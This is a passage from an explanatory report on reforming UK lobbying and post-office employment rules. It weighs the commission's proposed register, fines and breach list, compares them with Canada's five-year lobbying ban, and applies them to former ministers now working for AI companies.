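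| Publication of details of WhatsApp messages and informal meetings | Departments leave most of these out of their lists | A decision by ministers |
| A maximum fine of about £75,000 for breaking lobbying law | The maximum is £7,500 | A consultation, then a change in the law |
| A public list of serious breaches of the job rules | No central list of offenders and their employers | A decision by ministers |
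| Possible sanctions for those breaches | Bad publicity is the main penalty | Probably a new Act |

#### The register

Wingate reports that consultants make up only about a fifth of British lobbyists and that those below the £90,000 VAT threshold don't have to register. The commission pointed out that big technology and defence companies do much of the most important lobbying for government contracts themselves. It wants to require them to register, drop the VAT threshold and end the exemption for organisations that lobby only incidentally.

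Under a proposal in Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026), lobbyists would have to register their clients, their communications with government, what they were lobbying about and how their organisation is funded. The funding information might be most useful for think tanks. For example, if the Tony Blair Institute had registered its work on the National Data Library, anyone looking up its contacts with Peter Kyle might also have found Larry Ellison's donations, but only if the law made organisations name their donors.

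Departments would put their own records of meetings on the same website, making it easier to spot anything missing from either side's records. The lobbying firm Flint Global, for example, would probably have had to explain whose interests it was representing when it arranged Douglas Alexander's meeting.

The register would also cover officials further down the civil service. Departments already publish the meetings of some directors, but mainly those in charge of finance or contracts, as Spotlight on Corruption (2026) explained in its submission to the review. The commission wants lobbyists to register contacts with every director, including whoever holds Imran Shafi's old post as DSIT's director of AI opportunities.

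#### Messages and special advisers

If departments had published all special advisers' meetings, the public would have learned about Varun Chandra's 16 meetings without freedom of information requests. People would also have known that Palantir was messaging a health minister, though they probably wouldn't have seen the messages, because the commission asked only for details of such exchanges.

Ministers would still have to keep and report their messages. Wingate notes that the Mandelson documents contained few messages from Starmer because he used WhatsApp's auto-delete function. The register would partly address this, since a company would have to declare its side of the conversation even if the minister's copy had disappeared.

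The commission also wants departments to submit their lists every month, and the government to publish them within two months of submission. On that timetable, Transparency International UK's November count of AI lobbying could probably have included July and August, Andy Burnham's first weeks as prime minister.

#### Fines

The commission suggested a maximum fine of £75,000 and asked the government to consult on the amount. The maximum is C$200,000 in Canada and €50,000 in Germany, according to Spotlight on Corruption. Even the proposed fine would be trivial for a large AI company. At the rate Microsoft pays Sunak, £75,000 would pay for less than ten hours of his time.

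The commission also said government should refuse to meet organisations about lobbying matters until they have registered, Allott reports. This would probably worry the companies more than a fine, which they can easily afford, because they can't easily win a contract or a change in the law without meetings.

#### Breaches of the job rules

The £75,000 fine would not apply to a former minister who broke the conditions on a new job, because those conditions aren't part of lobbying law. For those breaches, the commission recommended publishing a central list of people found to have seriously broken the rules on jobs after office, along with the companies that employ them. Byline Times (2026) calls this a "red list".

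Including employers on an official list of rule-breakers is a good idea. If AI companies hire former politicians partly to look trustworthy, as The Spectator Australia argued, they would not want to appear on it. But the list can only include breaches that someone discovers, and a former minister who passes on confidential information in a private conversation may leave no evidence.

On tougher penalties, the commission said only that the Cabinet Office should "explore the potential" for sanctions, including sanctions against employers. This is much weaker than its advice on the register. The Labour MP Phil Brickell overstated it when he wrote that the commission had already recommended "meaningful sanctions", in an article that Geoghegan (2026) published as *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*

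The commission also complained that the eight bodies that now assess jobs after office do not coordinate enough. A common standard might have stopped DSIT from copying the same exceptions into lobbying bans for very different jobs.

### Sunak, Osborne and Clifford under the new rules

These reforms would have changed almost nothing for Sunak. Nobody has accused him of breaking his conditions, so he would not have appeared on the list of breaches. The register would have covered Anthropic's and Microsoft's lobbying, but not the strategic advice he gave them in private.

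Under these reforms, Osborne would still have needed no clearance to join OpenAI. But the company would have had to register its lobbying, and the records would have shown who attended its meetings with ministers. The public could then have checked whether OpenAI was using him to approach the British government.

The commission does not appear to have proposed extending the job rules to direct ministerial appointees, so Clifford could still have gone to Anthropic without clearance. But it does want lobbyists to register contacts with senior government advisers, paid or unpaid. If his post as Starmer's AI adviser had counted as senior enough, Anthropic would have had to record any lobbying of him in early 2025, when the government was signing its agreement with the company. Any entries would have helped show whether he had a part in the agreement.

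### What campaigners want beyond this

Spotlight on Corruption doubts that naming people will deter them, and wants legally enforceable rules on jobs after office, with stronger sanctions. It also wants departments to publish details of secondments into and out of government, which would have put Tom Westgarth's time at DSIT on the official record.

The group wants ministers to have to declare much smaller shareholdings. MPs have to declare shares worth more than £70,000 and peers those worth more than £100,000, while the thresholds for members of the devolved parliaments range from £25,000 in Northern Ireland to £38,855 in Scotland. The group also wants the government to publish how it is managing each conflict of interest. In Lord Stockwood's case, this would have been more useful than a lower threshold, because his shares were already in the register.

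Campaigners also want a compulsory code of conduct for lobbyists, which Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules* describes as an improvement to make "in time". The commission left the question of a code open and may return to it once the register has been running for a while.

A register would show who gets meetings but would not help others get them. In earlier research, Spotlight on Corruption found that 92% of the Department for Business and Trade's meetings under the last government were with corporations and 2% were with civil society groups. The group wants ministers to seek out people they rarely hear from, and suggests using citizens' assemblies. Child-safety and copyright campaigners might gain more from these changes than from better records.

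*Call for rules on MPs second jobs and lobbying* (Black, 2026), a blog post based on a Mirror article, reports that some people want to ban all second jobs for MPs. Their main target is Nigel Farage, who earned more than £2m outside Parliament in two years. But a complete ban, unlike anything in the commission's report, would also have forced Sunak to choose between his seat and his jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft. Tom Tugendhat would have faced the same choice over Brox.ai. The Commons Standards Committee is reviewing second jobs and has not yet published its findings.

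### The objections

#### Putting able people off

The commission warned that a more punitive system could deter talented people and "seriously undermine the future resilience of the civil service". Spotlight on Corruption replied that the government arguably shouldn't be hiring people who are put off by fair and clear rules.

That is a good answer for ministers, who have other reasons to go into politics and plenty of other careers afterwards. It is less convincing for an engineer at the AI Security Institute, who may have only a handful of other employers to choose from, all of them AI companies. Strict rules for ministers and senior advisers, with lighter ones for technical staff who don't award contracts or set policy, would avoid most of the problem.

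Telling people the rules before they join would also help. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba) complained in its *21st Report April 2020 to March 2024* that the government had never made clear which jobs were acceptable after office, and it wanted people to know this when they entered government service. An engineer who knows that a government job comes with a one-year lobbying ban can decide whether to accept it on those terms. They would then have less reason to feel badly treated than someone who discovers the ban after accepting an offer from Google.

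#### Restraint of trade

English courts won't normally enforce a contract that limits someone's future work unless the limit protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. A two-year ban on lobbying former colleagues would probably pass that test more easily than a two-year ban on working for any AI company, because the person could still earn a living in the industry. Parliament could avoid the test by putting the restriction in an Act, but ministers would then have to decide how to punish people who broke it.

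The commission heard that only criminal sanctions would make the job rules enforceable. But *Upholding standards in public life*, published in 2021 by its predecessor, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, recommended widening the rules and enforcing them through legal arrangements. Contracts could bind civil servants and special advisers fairly easily, since they already sign them. Ministers don't have employment contracts, so they would need something like the deed that the last Conservative government promised.

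#### The burden on small organisations

Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, has proposed a narrower law that would extend the existing register to in-house lobbyists. When the Lords debated it on 3 July, six days before the commission reported, the Conservative Baroness Finn said the law could cover "almost all persons communicating with ministers". She feared the paperwork would discourage businesses and charities from speaking to government, according to Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine ‘sunlight’ on UK Government lobbying*.

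Her objection applies at least as strongly to the commission's register, which would cover more contacts. A charity with three staff might struggle to record every conversation with a director, while OpenAI could hire someone to do it. Campaigners want lower fees for small organisations, but the time spent keeping records would probably burden those organisations more than the fee.

Scottish law exempts most organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff from registering their lobbying, so Spotlight on Corruption is only partly right that small businesses and charities already have to register there. Britain could copy this exemption, which does not cover bodies that represent other people's interests. If it did cover them, a group of AI companies could set up a tiny trade association and lobby through it unregistered.

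Most of the lobbying industry wants a stricter register. Mace's *New lobbying recommendations* (2026) reports that the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, a professional body for lobbyists, welcomed the proposals as "comprehensive and positive". Consultants have a commercial reason to support a stricter register, since they have to declare their clients and their in-house rivals don't have to declare anything. But their support makes it harder to argue that such a register would be unworkable.

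#### Catching people who break the rules

Many breaches of the job rules would be hard to prove whatever the penalty, but the register would make one kind easier to detect. If departments named the people at each meeting, a journalist could compare those names with the published advice letters and find a former minister who was lobbying during a ban. The commission's strongest proposal on lobbying might therefore do more to enforce the job rules than its cautious suggestions about sanctions.

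### Canada's five-year ban

Canada has had a much longer lobbying ban since 2008. Its Lobbying Act bars ministers, their staff and senior officials from lobbying the federal government for pay for five years after they leave office. The ban has also covered members of Parliament and senators since 2010. It applies automatically, without an adviser having to include it in a letter to a former minister, although the Commissioner of Lobbying can grant exemptions.

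The ban has a large gap, because employees of a corporation may still lobby for their employer if lobbying isn't a significant part of their work. For years the commissioner took "significant" to mean a fifth of their time. A former politician with a broad advisory role at an AI company could therefore still call a minister occasionally, and those calls may be the most valuable.

A Canadian court has enforced the ban. Bruce Carson, a former senior adviser to Prime Minister Stephen Harper, lobbied for energy organisations within five years of leaving that job. He was convicted in 2016 and fined C$50,000. The case shows that such a rule can be enforced, but enforcement was slow, since the lobbying took place between 2009 and 2011. One conviction is also little evidence of how many people obeyed the ban, and even less of whether it changed any government decision.

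A five-year ban in Britain would have stopped David Cameron from lobbying ministers for Greensill, which he did less than four years after leaving Downing Street, unless he qualified for the exception for company employees. Nick Clegg would have been banned from lobbying British ministers when he joined Facebook in 2018. Sunak's ban would run until at least July 2029. Osborne would still have been free to lobby for OpenAI, because he left government in 2016 and Parliament in 2017. Clifford would also have been free to lobby if the ban had applied only to the people covered by Britain's current rules on jobs after office.

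Canada's Conflict of Interest Act also bars former ministers, for two years, from joining any organisation with which they had direct and significant official dealings in their last year in office. Under this rule, Sunak could probably still have joined Anthropic, since Acoba recorded only one meeting with the company, more than a year before he left office. Joining Microsoft would have been more doubtful, because he announced its £2.5bn investment in November 2023, about eight months before he left. Konrad von Finckenstein, the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, who enforces the Act, told a parliamentary committee that it needed updating, according to his office's *Annual report under the Act* (2026).

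In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended letting the authorities ban lobbying for longer, up to five years. In the AI cases, though, the length of the ban matters less than whom it covers and whether anyone can tell when it is broken.

### What the government has accepted

Ministers promised in March to "swiftly respond" to the commission's recommendations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*, but they did not promise to legislate. When an MP asked that month about a new lobbying law, Nick Thomas-Symonds said the government would respond to the review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Integrity Commission and Lobbying* (2026). On the day the report came out, a spokesperson said the government would consider it carefully and reply "in a timely manner".

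Burnham became prime minister later that month. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government had already described the report as a chance for the new leader to show that he took ethics seriously. In October, the Ethics and Integrity Commission used its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* to urge Burnham to speed up reform. Nine days later, Chalmers wrote in the commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that "momentum has slowed" and that major improvements were at risk of being lost. But he credited the government with progress on political finance and the powers of the Independent Adviser.

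On 24 November Brickell complained that there was still no response. The next day he was due to lead a debate on lobbying in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, and demand that ministers act on the report. MPs can question a minister there, but they can't change the law or bind the government to a policy. As of early December, the government appears not to have announced that it accepts any of the recommendations.

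That month's other promises were vaguer. When the government released more documents about Mandelson, Burnham pledged "political reform" to limit the power of vested interests. According to Wingate, in *PM says political culture since Mandelson appointment has not changed enough*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would strengthen its policy on conflicts of interest in appointments. Depending on the details, a stronger policy could help with cases like Clifford's, since ministers appointed him directly. But his conflict at ARIA arose four years after his appointment, when he accepted another job, so better checks before he was appointed would not have been enough.

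A delay of this length is not unusual. The last Conservative government did not answer the 2021 recommendations until July 2023, in *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government* (2023). According to Black, the commission's report was the fourth independent review since 2021 to find the lobbying rules inadequate.

Burnham could act on several proposals without waiting for Parliament. Departments could start publishing special advisers' meetings, informal contacts and monthly lists as soon as ministers tell them to. The Cabinet Office is responsible for the rules on jobs after office, so it could bring direct appointees like Clifford under them and publish the list of serious breaches. The Civil Service Commission's November review of the rules for senior officials and special advisers gives ministers another chance to change them.

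The full register needs an Act of Parliament, and the commission urged the government to start drafting one immediately. Hayter's bill could bring in-house lobbyists onto the register sooner, but a bill from a backbench peer has little chance of becoming law without government support. In July the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Anderson refused to support it because the commission had not yet reported, but it has now done so.
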